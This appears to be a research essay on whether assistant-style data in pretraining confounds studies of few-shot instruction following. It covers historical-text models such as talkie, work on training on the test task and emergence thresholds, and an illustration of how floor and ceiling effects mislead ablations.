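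GPT-3's use of examples fits this view less well, since on most tasks small models already had the ability and it grew stronger with scale. *Efficient Large Scale Language Modeling with Mixtures of Experts* (2021) allows for both possibilities, describing these behaviours as ones that "emerge or amplify at scale". The difference matters a great deal for an ablation, because a sensitive test could detect a weak version of an ability in a 1-billion-parameter model only if that ability amplifies.

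The evidence from before ChatGPT isn't enough to decide between these. Brown and colleagues tested models of a wide range of sizes, but on few open-ended requests, and FLAN's change of direction concerns training on instructions after pretraining. We lack results from a series of clean base models, from small to large, tested on varied requests with a few examples in the prompt.

### talkie, a model trained on text from before 1931

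Historical text offers a way to build such a series today. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) present a base model with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. The text comes from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They chose the end of 1930 as the cutoff because works up to then are in the public domain in the United States.

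Training talkie took about 2.0e22 FLOP by the 6ND formula. That is more than three times the compute used for the largest target model in the previous section's ranking experiments, but a fifteenth of the compute used for GPT-3.

Some later text did slip into the training data. An earlier 7-billion-parameter version, when asked who was president in 1936, correctly named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed New Deal laws. The 13-billion-parameter model can also give details about the Second World War and the United Nations. This happens when a library records the wrong date for a document, or when an old book has a modern introduction. Such leaks would ruin an experiment on predicting the future, but they are less serious here because later text such as an introduction from 1960 still contains no chatbot transcripts.

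Levine and colleagues also trained a second model with the same architecture and compute on FineWeb, a public corpus of web pages. FineWeb includes crawls from after the release of ChatGPT, so this "modern twin" may have trained on some chatbot transcripts. The twin did better on standard tests on average. The two models were similar in basic language understanding and numeracy, but talkie was further behind on knowledge. When the researchers removed questions that would make no sense to someone in 1930, the gap shrank by roughly half.

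### Learning Python from examples

Levine and colleagues tested whether talkie could use examples to write Python programs, a subject its corpus could hardly have covered. They gave HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, to several pairs of historical and modern models trained with different amounts of compute. Each prompt contained a few randomly chosen Python functions as examples, followed by the start of a new function with a description of what it should do. The model had 100 attempts at each problem, and the problem counted as solved if at least one program was correct.

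The historical models improved slowly but steadily with compute, though they did far worse than the modern ones, which had seen code during pretraining. Every correct program the historical models wrote was either a single simple line, such as adding two inputs, or a small change to a program in the prompt. In the best example, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places along the alphabet, and talkie had to write the decoding function. It copied the encoding function and changed a plus sign to a minus sign.

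Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. That may be so, but 100 attempts leave a lot of room for luck. If a model's chance of success on one attempt is q, its chance of succeeding at least once is

1 − (1 − q)¹⁰⁰

A program that the model gets right once in a thousand attempts will count as solved about 9.5% of the time, and one that it gets right once in a hundred, 63% of the time. A model that copies the encoding function with small random changes could produce the minus sign by chance, without understanding decoding. To tell whether this happened, we'd need to know how often talkie made that change compared with other one-character changes.

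The generous scoring is useful because it can detect progress in models that would nearly always fail on a single attempt, and it did. We would expect the slow rise if learning from examples gets stronger with scale, at least for small edits. The rise does not yet show a point at which historical models begin to write longer programs of their own.

Python is an unusually hard test of instruction following, though, because the model has to learn the notation and the task from the same few examples. Most requests to an assistant are in a language that the model already handles well, so talkie could be poor at Python and much better at summarising a letter. The more relevant experiment would give the base model a few worked examples and a variety of requests in English, but Levine and colleagues don't report one.

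### How talkie became a chatbot

They turned talkie into a conversational model and tried to avoid using modern instruction data. They first extracted instruction-response pairs from historical works with a regular structure, including etiquette and letter-writing manuals, cookbooks, dictionaries, encyclopedias and fable collections. Training on these pairs taught the model a simple chat format.

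The next stage used direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones. The researchers generated prompts for tasks such as summarising a document or answering a direct question. The model wrote answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a modern assistant from Anthropic, judged them. During this stage, the judge's average rating of how well the model followed instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5 on prompts kept out of training. Finally, the researchers trained talkie on selected conversations between it and another modern assistant, Claude Opus 4.6.

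The judge's preferences still shaped the answers in the second stage, although it didn't write them. After this training, the 7-billion-parameter version wrote in listicles, the numbered lists that are common on the modern web but unusual in a letter from 1910. *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of how well models can represent the past, also scored generated text for how human it seems, and concluded that no model fully avoids a style shared by language models.

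This limits what we can learn from talkie's chat version. A model trained on the manuals, which are human text, scored about 2.0. The increase to 3.4 came with the help of a modern assistant, so it can't show what human text alone provides. Claude also judged the results, and the training was meant to satisfy Claude's preferences, so some of the increase may reflect a better match with those preferences. An independent test would be more convincing.

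### Tests of other historical models

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) provide some independent tests in *A Language Model from 1913*. They trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters, on a corpus that ends in 1913, and compared it with four other historical models and two modern ones. The table shows the base models' accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and on HellaSwag. Guessing gives about 25% on both.

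| Model | Parameters | Text up to | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mr. Chatterbox | 0.34B | 1899 | 33.9% | 28.2% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1.22B | 1875 | 30.3% | 25.9% |
| GPT-1900 | 3.29B | 1900 | 36.7% | 32.3% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24B | 1913 | 43.3% | 36.1% |
| talkie | 13B | 1930 | 55.8% | 49.8% |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.55B | 2019 | 50.8% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4B | 2025 | 77.4% | 65.9% |

Among the historical models, scores generally rise with size, but the larger models also tend to be trained on more text, and that text tends to be cleaned more carefully. We therefore can't infer a size threshold from this table. Also, neither test involves carrying out a request.

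Luo and colleagues also repeated something like the LIMA experiment on their base model. They built 1,000 pairs of instructions and replies, in which each reply uses only words from a historical passage or from a short list that includes "the" and "this". Claude Opus wrote the instructions, and people checked them. They then added 30 longer dialogues. After training on this set, TypewriterLM won 46.5% of comparisons with GPT-1900 on 376 open-ended requests. GPT-1900 is less than half TypewriterLM's size but was trained on replies from modern language models.

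They then tried IFEval, which gives instructions that a program can check, such as writing a minimum number of words. On the 263 prompts that suited historical models, talkie's chat version followed 22.6% of the individual instructions under strict scoring, and GPT-1900 followed 15.4%. The TypewriterLM version trained on the small set did significantly worse than talkie on all four of the test's measures. Another version, trained on 287,860 pairs with historical replies, did significantly worse than talkie on only one.

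A thousand examples thus did much less for TypewriterLM than for LLaMA, which had nine times as many parameters. The second view predicts this, but LLaMA's far larger and cleaner corpus could also explain it. To tell the two explanations apart, someone would have to give the same thousand examples to a modern base model of TypewriterLM's size.

Luo and colleagues tested the models' knowledge by describing historical events and asking what had happened and in what year. Under strict scoring, the base version of talkie correctly answered 2.9% of the questions about events before its cutoff, and the chat version 34.5%. Some of the additional facts may have come from the encyclopedias or the conversations with Claude, but the base model probably had most of the knowledge already and usually failed to produce it when asked a direct question.

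So a clean base model with 13 billion parameters can score near the floor on plain questions even when the knowledge needed to answer many of them is accessible. But the prompts in this test contained no worked examples, and adding a few might have closed much of the gap. The test also left out the modern twin. Without its score, we can't tell whether talkie failed because it lacked assistant-style data or because base models of this size usually answer plain questions badly.

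*Chronologic* found a similar unevenness in talkie. The chat version did best of the versions tested, but it appeared to struggle with the complexity of fill-in-the-gap questions. On tasks that require a passage suited to a given historical setting, it outperformed GPT-4o and the other models with downloadable weights. This is some evidence that its trouble with gaps comes from difficulty with complicated instructions rather than poor command of the language.

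### Why the twins are not an ablation

talkie-lm, the project's account on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, offers the modern twin for "controlled comparisons between vintage and modern models". The comparison does control for architecture and compute. It doesn't isolate assistant-style data, because the two corpora differ in nearly everything else: subjects, vocabulary, style, the mix of sources and the quality of the transcription.

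GPT-2 XL shows how much these other differences matter. It scored almost the same as talkie on HellaSwag with less than an eighth of the parameters. Chatbot transcripts can't explain this advantage, because OpenAI trained GPT-2 XL on web pages from before 2020, which, like talkie's training data, contain no ChatGPT output.

Some of the advantage comes from the wording of the test. Luo and colleagues took HellaSwag questions about timeless activities, such as cooking and fishing, and had Claude rewrite 2,048 of them in the prose of the 1800s. GPT-2 XL's accuracy fell from 48.2% on the timeless questions to 41.2% on the rewritten ones, while talkie's stayed about level, at 51.2% and 52.3%. This widened talkie's lead from 3 points to 11. A test of instruction following would likewise favour talkie if it were based on Edwardian letters, and would put it at a disadvantage if it used the casual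 English of 2026.

Scanning errors hold talkie back as well. There was no digital publishing in 1930, so every page had to be converted from an image to text by optical character recognition (OCR) software. In controlled experiments, Levine and colleagues found that models trained on the raw output of conventional OCR reached only 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions with the same compute. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. Newer OCR systems based on language models make fewer mistakes, but they sometimes insert modern facts into old documents.

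One way to read the 70% is as a multiplier on compute, which would make talkie's 2.0e22 FLOP equivalent to about 1.4e22. That loss is real but small compared with the fifteenfold gap in compute between talkie and GPT-3. The errors could harm few-shot learning more than the average suggests, because garbling a page destroys the regular layouts, such as a question above its answer or a word beside its definition, from which a model might learn to continue a pattern.

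A more basic problem is that talkie's pre-1931 training text differs in content from the modern web and its forums, which people usually have in mind when they think human text can teach instruction following. It has catechisms, household manuals and letters to the editor, but probably much less informal exchange between someone who needs help and someone who gives it. talkie therefore lacks both assistant-style data and much of the ordinary text that a proper clean arm should keep.

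This makes success by a historical model much more informative than failure. If the base version of talkie carried out varied requests after a few examples, that would be strong evidence that the ability requires neither chatbot text nor web text, even at 2e22 FLOP. If it failed, the cause might be its size, scanning errors in its training data, or a lack of forum posts or assistant-style data.

### The larger model

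A bigger historical model would help separate the effect of size from other factors. In April 2026, Levine and colleagues wrote that they were training one at the level of GPT-3 and hoped to release it that summer. They also estimated that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model similar in capability to the original ChatGPT.

There is no sign of the GPT-3-level model as of early October 2026. In mid-September, the project's page still described it as a plan for the summer. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), from the same month, called the 13-billion-parameter talkie one of the largest models of its kind.

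Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle. At the earlier rate of one dollar per 1e18 FLOP, a run with GPT-3's compute would cost about $320,000. That compute could train a model of roughly 52 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of text. Comparing this model with talkie on the same requests, with the same few examples in the prompt, would show how far scale alone takes a model that has never trained on a chatbot's replies, provided both models trained on text of the same quality. The researchers are building a new OCR system and plan to transcribe the corpus again, so for a fair comparison they would also have to retrain a model of talkie's size on the cleaner text.

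## The view that assistant data lowers the scale at which ability appears

If few-shot instruction following has a threshold of scale, the threshold may differ between corpora. On a third view, assistant-style data lowers it, so a 1-billion-parameter model trained with such data can do what a model trained without it can do only at a much larger size. The small model's success would be real, but it would not show that a large model needs the data too.

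The main evidence comes from exam-style tests. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compares 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. It defines "training on the test task" as any use of knowledge about a test when training a model, which would include adding thousands of other multiple-choice questions to the pretraining data. This differs from leakage, where the test questions themselves get into the corpus.

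### Newer models against older ones

The researchers split the models at November 2023 because technical reports began to mention such practices in late 2023. The developers of Qwen, OLMo 1.7 and MAP-Neo included instruction data in pretraining, and StableLM 2's developers rewrote some of their pretraining data to look more like question answering. Google and Meta chose the data mixtures for Gemma and Llama 3 through ablations scored on benchmarks. This can have a similar effect even without added instruction data, because the mixture that scores best is likely to resemble the tests.

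All the models were tested on MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that take several steps to solve, with five worked examples in each prompt. At equal pretraining compute, the newer models scored 7 percentage points higher than the older ones on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on the same data and tested it again. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions (30 million tokens) from the training sets of other benchmarks. For GSM8K they used about 600,000 mathematics problems with solutions (200 million tokens). On both tests, the newer models' lead shrank to about half a point, which was not statistically significant. Older models gained far more than newer ones, and many rose from chance level by ten points or more.

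### The fitted formula

To measure the lead at equal compute, the researchers fitted this formula to the scores:

A = α max(0, log C − c_e) + θN + r

A is accuracy, C is pretraining compute, and the last term, r, is the accuracy of guessing, which is 25% on MMLU and about zero on GSM8K. The threshold, c_e, is on a logarithmic scale in the formula, but the researchers report it in FLOP. Below the threshold, max(0, log C − c_e) is zero, so adding compute doesn't raise accuracy. Above it, accuracy rises linearly with log C, with slope α.

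N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for the others, so θ is the average lead of the newer models at equal compute. Before fine-tuning, θ was 0.073 on MMLU and 0.191 on GSM8K.

The formula adds the same θ at every level of compute, even for models too small to beat guessing. A positive θ could therefore come from a lower threshold, a steeper slope or an equal gain at all sizes, so the 7-point lead doesn't by itself show that the threshold moved. The evidence that it moved comes from a second set of fits, for which the researchers tested only the older models at several points during fine-tuning.

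| Test | Fine-tuning examples | Threshold (FLOP) | R² of a straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0 | 1.3e22 | 0.63 |
| MMLU | 6,400 | 5.6e21 | 0.80 |
| MMLU | 16,000 | 1.1e21 | 0.91 |
| MMLU | 64,000 | 5.6e20 | 0.95 |
| GSM8K | 0 | 2.2e22 | 0.52 |
| GSM8K | 16,000 | 9.1e21 | 0.67 |
| GSM8K | 64,000 | 4.2e21 | 0.78 |
| GSM8K | 320,000 | 1.3e21 | 0.86 |

On MMLU, 64,000 examples lowered the threshold by a factor of 23. That is roughly the difference in compute between the 6.9-billion-parameter and 410-million-parameter Pythia models from the research group EleutherAI. At the training set's average example length, these examples total about 19 million tokens, while each Pythia model was pretrained on 300 billion.

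The last column gives the share of the variation in accuracy that a straight line with no threshold explains. On MMLU, it rises from 0.63 before fine-tuning to 0.95 after, so a researcher could predict the larger models' scores from the smaller models' scores much better after fine-tuning.

The threshold on these tests therefore depends on the training data as well as on compute. In an ablation, researchers change the training data between the two arms, so the treatment can move the threshold.

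### Did the threshold disappear or only move?

An earlier preprint with the same title, by Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), claims that instances of emergence "largely vanish" after the correction. The published version says they disappear gradually as models train on the task.

Even this claim may be a little too strong. By the 6ND formula, only two of the older models, the smallest Pythias, used less than 5.6e20 FLOP. With so few models below that level, a straight line would fit well even if a threshold remained, so the results are equally consistent with a threshold that has moved below nearly every model in the sample.

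The estimated threshold of 1.3e22 FLOP for models without fine-tuning is also uncertain. Every older model below it is a Pythia, so the estimate depends heavily on one model family and its training corpus. The 12-billion-parameter Pythia used 2.2e22 FLOP, which is above the threshold, and still did no better than guessing. The fall in the threshold is more trustworthy than the 1.3e22 estimate because it comes from comparing the same models before and after fine-tuning.

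### What the newer models had learned

Newer models might score higher on MMLU because they know more, or because they are better at multiple-choice questions. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues distinguished between these explanations by changing the question format.

Suppose a question asks which gas plants absorb. In the cloze format, the prompt contains only the question, and the model's answer is the candidate, such as "carbon dioxide" or "nitrogen", to which it assigns the highest probability as a continuation. In the multiple-choice format, the prompt lists the candidates beside the letters A to D, and the model has to pick a letter. Both formats test the same fact, but the second also requires the model to connect an answer with its letter.

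HellaSwag and ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, normally use the cloze format, in which newer and older models did about equally well. Rewording the questions as multiple choice gave the newer models a lead of 12 points on ARC-Challenge and 11 on HellaSwag. Fine-tuning every model on the multiple-choice data for MMLU reduced both leads to about one point, although that data was not designed for either test.

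They also did the reverse and put MMLU into the cloze format, and the newer models' lead fell from about 7 points to less than one. The newer models seem to have learned how to take multiple-choice tests rather than simply memorised MMLU. Memorised answers would not have helped with the reworded ARC questions, and should still have helped somewhat with the cloze version of MMLU.

Comparing three families of models leads to the same conclusion. EleutherAI trained Pythia on the Pile, a set of curated datasets that probably contains few test-like questions. Meta trained Llama 2 mostly on web data, which may contain more, and Alibaba included instruction data in the pretraining of Qwen 1.5. Before fine-tuning, Qwen 1.5 was ahead of both other families at equal compute on MMLU and GSM8K. Every Pythia model was at chance, so the Pythia scores alone showed no benefit from making the models larger.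 After the same fine-tuning, all three families improved with compute at about the same rate and from about the same level.

This matters for anyone who uses a model family like Pythia as a clean baseline. Pythia failed on MMLU mostly because it had too little training on the test's format, and 30 million tokens of such training were enough to correct the problem.

### Why a smoother score does not remove the threshold

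Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many thresholds come from all-or-nothing scoring, and recommended continuous scores such as the Brier score. For a multiple-choice question, the Brier score is the sum of the squared differences between the probability a model gives each option and the ideal value, which is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the rest. A perfect model scores 0, and a model that spreads its probability evenly over four options scores 0.75.

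Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that MMLU performance improved sharply only beyond a certain amount of compute, even when measured by the Brier score, which should show steady progress that accuracy misses. The same happened with the multiple-choice versions of ARC and HellaSwag, at around 1e22 to 1e23 FLOP. In the cloze format, ARC and HellaSwag showed no threshold, even when scored by accuracy.

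On these tests, changing the questions or the training data moved or removed the threshold, but changing the scoring method did not. This is probably because a model that cannot yet match answers to letters won't give the correct letter more probability, even if it has learned the subject. These findings don't refute Schaeffer and colleagues' results on arithmetic.

### Could something else explain the lead?

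Newer and older models differ in many ways besides instruction data. Developers improved their filtering, trained small models on more tokens, and used web crawls that probably contain more chatbot transcripts. The comparison between models trained before and after November 2023 isn't randomized, so we can't tell from it which difference produced the newer models' lead.

Moving the dividing date to September 2023 or January 2024 gave similar results, and so did dividing the models by language instead of date. Models trained on both English and Chinese text led those trained mainly on English by 9 points on MMLU and 12 on GSM8K, and that lead also vanished after fine-tuning. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues present this as a check on their results. It also shows that groups defined by something other than date can have a large gap at equal compute that disappears after fine-tuning.

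In the 2024 preprint's experiment, a random half of the older models was fine-tuned on the task data. That half moved ahead of the other by 9 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K, close to the lead of the newer models. The published version instead compares older models with fine-tuned copies of themselves, and the copies led by 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K. In both experiments, the lead disappeared when all the models were then fine-tuned on the task data. These results show that task data is enough to produce a lead of this size, but not that the newer models' developers produced it in the same way.

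The researchers also trained a classifier to tell newer models from older ones using only their compute and accuracy. It was right 65% of the time with MMLU scores and 74% with GSM8K scores. When they replaced the older models with fine-tuned copies, it was right about 52% of the time on both, barely better than chance. But with only 56 models, this test could easily miss a modest difference.

### Follow-ups and partial replies

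Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) independently found the same shift in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*. They used checkpoints saved during the training of the OpenLLaMA models, which have 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, and measured scale by pretraining loss instead of compute. Fine-tuning let models with a worse loss beat chance on MMLU and GSM8K, and fine-tuning on more examples let still weaker models do so. For MMLU, they had to fine-tune on the test set and score on the validation set. They still saw a threshold on MMLU when they used a continuous score.

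The first OpenLLaMA model to beat chance on MMLU without fine-tuning was trained with about 5e22 FLOP. This is roughly four times the threshold of 1.3e22 that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fitted to their mixed group of models, which is another reason not to treat that threshold as a constant.

Snell and colleagues went on to predict the threshold for models that have not been fine-tuned. If D is the number of fine-tuning examples, they model the threshold as

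E(D) = k (log D)^a + C

where k, a and C are fitted numbers and C no longer stands for compute. They fit the curve to small models fine-tuned on different amounts of data, then follow it back to the handful of examples in a prompt. The predictions came within 0.1 nats of the true threshold on four tests. But they worked only for models with up to about four times the compute on MMLU and GSM8K, and about twice on the other two tests. A typical academic ablation would need to reach several hundred thousand times further to get to frontier scale.

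The same work also compares two versions of OpenLLaMA that differ only in their pretraining corpora, so this comparison doesn't depend on fine-tuning. With the two versions matched by loss on a common set of web text, the second beat chance earlier on MMLU and on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. This is direct evidence that pretraining data can move a threshold. Snell and colleagues attribute the difference to better data in general, and the comparison doesn't link it to assistant-style data.

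In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) extended the correction to 61 models and 24 tests, fine-tuning each model separately for each test. The average rank correlation between pairs of tests rose from 0.52 to 0.76, and the correlation rose for 274 of the 276 pairs. However, the largest models had 14 billion parameters, and only two of the tests required a model to write its answer. The researchers left out seven other tests of this kind because of the computing they require and because they are too hard for the smallest models.

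*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) partly challenges the practice of giving every model the same fine-tuning. Wang and Heckel fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets, and its accuracy on 500 mathematics problems varied by over 16% depending on the dataset. The choice of dataset can therefore favour some models even when all of them receive the same fine-tuning. This choice may matter less with more data, such as the 600,000 examples used for GSM8K.

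Wang and Heckel's alternative uses reinforcement learning. They train the model on one problem with a known answer, then let it attempt each test question many times and reward it for matching its most common answer. This closed most of the gap between base models and versions that developers had fine-tuned for reasoning. Since a model can't learn much mathematics from one solved problem, the base models must already have had most of the ability, although Qwen2.5 may have acquired it from the synthetic mathematics text in its pretraining data.

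One group of models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, kept its lead after equal fine-tuning. DeepSeek had trained these models on the output of a much stronger model, and Wang and Heckel suggest that such training can improve reasoning. If so, chatbot transcripts in a corpus might also improve a model's reasoning as well as make it familiar with requests and replies, and equal fine-tuning would not fully cancel their effect.

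### From exam questions to open-ended requests

None of this work tested whether assistant-style data lowers the scale at which open-ended instruction following appears. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues left out IFEval because it measures instruction following and their models were base models.

Some of these findings should carry over. A base model that answers a request with more requests has a problem similar to that of a model that has learned the right answer to a multiple-choice question but can't pick its letter. In both cases, the model may have the knowledge it needs, but the form of the task is unfamiliar. Assistant-style data contains many examples of the form, so it very likely affects the size at which a model begins to reply properly.

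The size of the effect is much less certain. Learning to choose among four letters is a small skill, and it may not fully transfer to questions with more options. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question, fine-tuning reduced the newer models' lead only from 3.6 to 2.4 points. When the researchers cut the questions to four options, fine-tuning reduced the lead from 4.9 to 1.6 points. Their training data mostly used the letters A to D, which suggests that part of what the models learned was tied to those letters.

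GSM8K is closer than MMLU to an assistant's work, because the model has to write out a solution, and problems with worked solutions fit the definition of assistant-style data. On GSM8K, 64,000 examples lowered the threshold by a factor of 5, compared with 23 on MMLU. Even 320,000 examples lowered the GSM8K threshold by only a factor of 17. The comparison is rough, since mathematics also demands more reasoning, but it gives some reason to expect a smaller shift when a model has to compose its answer.

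The scale at which ability appears may also be lower to begin with for written answers. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tracks when, during pretraining, a model can retrieve facts in response to different kinds of question. The model could do so by completing a sentence after 70,000 training steps, by answering an open question after 85,000 and by answering a multiple-choice question after 99,000. Negated multiple-choice questions took 868,000 steps. A threshold measured on MMLU, which is multiple-choice, may therefore be too high for open questions, which would leave less room for assistant-style data to lower it.

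The strongest evidence against carrying the result over is the reversal Wei and colleagues found with FLAN, where instruction data helped with new types of task only in models with at least 68 billion parameters. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, by contrast, found that training on the type of task being tested helped a model with only 410 million. Both results make sense if practice lowers the scale needed for the kind of task practised, but applying instructions to a new kind of task still requires a large model. An assistant's users ask for both kinds, so contamination might help a model with 1 billion parameters on common requests, such as summaries and factual questions, but not on unusual ones.

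As with FLAN, the data was added through fine-tuning, not as a small part of a pretraining corpus. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues say that their causal conclusions depend on these two ways of training being reasonably similar. The classifier could not tell fine-tuned older models from newer ones, which supports this assumption for overall scores, but not for how much data is needed or when in training it must be added.

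Pretraining can also include task-like text without any instruction data. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that ranks documents by their similarity to benchmark examples and keeps the top 10% of tokens. A corpus filtered this way could lower the scale at which ability appears on a test, even if people wrote every document. A clean arm trained on it would not be contaminated, but its score would depend on how closely the selected human text resembled the test.

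Equal fine-tuning can't settle the question for instruction following as easily as it did for MMLU. Fine-tuning both models on requests and replies gives assistant data to the model that was pretrained without it, and the experiment then measures how well each model can be turned into an assistant. Even a set as small as LIMA's 1,000 examples raises this problem, because the original question is what a base model does with only a few examples in the prompt.

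## How a threshold produces null and misleading comparisons

Researchers can run an ablation correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. If few-shot instruction following emerges only above some threshold of compute, and assistant-style data lowers that threshold, the gap between models trained on clean and contaminated data depends on how much compute is used. The same pair of corpora can produce no gap in small models, a large gap in medium-sized models and no gap in very large ones.

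The numbers below are an illustration. Suppose a test offers four options per question, so that guessing scores 0.25, and suppose that ambiguous questions and wrong answer keys hold even the best model to 0.80. In between, accuracy rises by 0.15 with each tenfold increase in pretraining compute. The clean arm starts to rise at 1.3e22 FLOP and the contaminated arm at 5.6e20, the thresholds that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fitted on MMLU before and after fine-tuning on 64,000 examples. The slope and the ceiling are assumptions, and so is the idea that both arms share them. For an arm with compute C and threshold T,

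accuracy = min(0.80, 0.25 + 0.15 × max(0, log₁₀(C/T)))

| Compute (FLOP) | Clean arm | Contaminated arm | Gap | Arms at a limit of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1e20 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0 | both at the floor |
| 1e21 | 0.250 | 0.288 | 0.038 | clean at the floor |
| 1e22 | 0.250 | 0.438 | 0.188 | clean at the floor |
| 1e23 | 0.383 | 0.588 | 0.205 | neither |
| 1e24 | 0.533 | 0.738 | 0.205 | neither |
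| 1e25 | 0.683 | 0.800 | 0.117 | contaminated at the ceiling |
| 1e26 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0 | both at the ceiling |

When neither arm is at the floor or ceiling, the gap between them is 0.15 × log₁₀(1.3e22/5.6e20), or 0.205, regardless of compute. In this example, assistant-style data has the same effect as 23 times more compute at every size above the lower threshold. But the test shows the full effect only between 1.3e22 FLOP, where the clean arm leaves the floor, and 2.6e24 FLOP, where the contaminated arm reaches the ceiling.

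The typical academic run of 6e20 FLOP is far below that range and would produce a gap of less than half a percentage point. The longer run of 3.2e22 FLOP would fall inside the range.

### Both arms at the floor

At 1e20 FLOP, models in both arms score at chance, so the experiment finds no effect. That result is correct for models of this size, but the data could still make a difference to larger ones.

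*Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (Madaan, Singh and colleagues, 2024) shows how little a test can detect when models score near chance. The researchers trained ten 7-billion-parameter models on 210 billion tokens each, or about 9e21 FLOP per model, changing only the random seed. The finished models averaged 25.9% on MMLU in its standard multiple-choice format, where chance is 25%. The researchers also tested each model at 21 points during training, and the rank correlation between its score and the amount of training was 0.09. So even comparing a model trained on 10 billion tokens with one trained on 210 billion would probably have given a null result. An ablation that changes 1% of the tokens is much less likely to show a difference.

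The same models averaged 37.5% on the cloze version of MMLU, with a correlation of 0.95, so they had been learning even though the standard test could not show it.

Comparisons of model designs have the same problem. For *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, which takes about 8e20 FLOP. In one test, the models were given the birth years of three people, told that three others were born in the same years, and asked for the birth years of the second group. Models of every design could only guess, so the test could not distinguish the designs. In preliminary results from models of 1 to 8 billion parameters trained on 1 to 2 trillion tokens, some differences between designs that had been hard to see at the smaller scale became clear.

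### Only the clean arm at the floor

In the illustration, assistant-style data is necessary only for models below a certain size. At 1e22 FLOP, the contaminated arm scores 0.44 and the clean arm scores at chance, but the clean arm also reaches 0.44 at 2.3e23 FLOP, less than the compute used for GPT-3. Someone who saw only the results at 1e22 FLOP could easily conclude, wrongly, that a model can't learn the task without assistant-style data.

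Testing several sizes can make this error more convincing. Suppose the researchers train both arms at 1e21, 3e21 and 1e22 FLOP. The contaminated arm improves steadily while the clean arm stays flat, so the gap grows from 0.04 to 0.11 to 0.19. If they extend both lines to 1e26, they will predict 0.80 for the contaminated arm and 0.25 for the clean one, when the true gap at that size is zero. The clean arm's results below its threshold can't be used to predict how fast it will improve once it passes that threshold.

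This case is also misleading about the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that nearly all of a model's capabilities come from pretraining. At 1e24 FLOP, the clean arm scores higher without any examples of requests and replies than the smaller model does with them. But at the smaller scale, the model scores at chance when trained on ordinary text alone, and adding the examples raises its score by 19 points. A critic who saw only that result could take it as evidence that the examples teach a capability.

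A supporter of the hypothesis might instead look only at the contaminated arm, where the base model can do the task, and correctly conclude that pretraining taught the model to do it. But as with Qwen2, this doesn't show that ordinary text was enough.

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* reports that some critics take the hypothesis to mean that a model with the knowledge and capabilities for a task should reach its best performance very easily. A clean model that needs 64,000 examples to score above the floor is hard to classify by that standard, because those examples are about 25 times the size of LIMA's training set but still tiny next to a pretraining corpus.

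The same work proposes a definition based on how complex a task remains for someone who already has a model's weights. It takes its measure of complexity from algorithmic information theory, as the length of the shortest program that does the task. The work covers three tasks, including instruction following, and uses base models with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters. This measure could show larger clean models getting closer to an ability, even if their test scores stayed at the minimum.

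### Both arms at the ceiling

At 1e26 FLOP, the gap disappears again. This null result is more informative than the one at the floor, because the clean arm has scored 0.80, which shows that ordinary text is enough to do well on this test. The result doesn't show that the two corpora are equally good, because the contaminated arm reached 0.80 at 2.6e24 FLOP and the clean arm only at 6.0e25. At the earlier rate of one dollar per 1e18 FLOP, reaching that score cost $2.6 million with the contaminated corpus and $60 million with the clean one.

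The ceiling can also make the effect of assistant-style data seem to shrink as models get larger. Between 1e24 and 1e25 FLOP, the gap falls from 0.205 to 0.117 because the contaminated arm has no room left to improve on the test. The data still has the same effect as training with 23 times more compute.

A harder test would separate the arms at 1e26 FLOP, but more of the small models would score at the floor. In the illustration, an arm's score rises from floor to ceiling as compute increases roughly 4,600-fold. Grok 4 used about 830,000 times as much compute as the typical academic run, so a test like this could not measure models at both scales.

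### A gap in format

A gap can also appear between two models with the same ability if one handles the test's format better. The thresholds in the illustration come from MMLU, so format could account for part of the 0.19 gap at 1e22 FLOP. Madaan and colleagues' models had nearly that much compute, and their scores on the same questions differed by almost 12 points between formats. A model from a contaminated arm with the same knowledge could outscore them on the standard version just because it had learned to answer by picking a letter.

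Cloze scores also depend on more than ability. Llama 3 70B scored 78.7% on standard MMLU and 60.6% on the cloze version, possibly because a capable model benefits from seeing the options side by side. So the choice of format can change the size of the gap between two arms, and perhaps which one is ahead.

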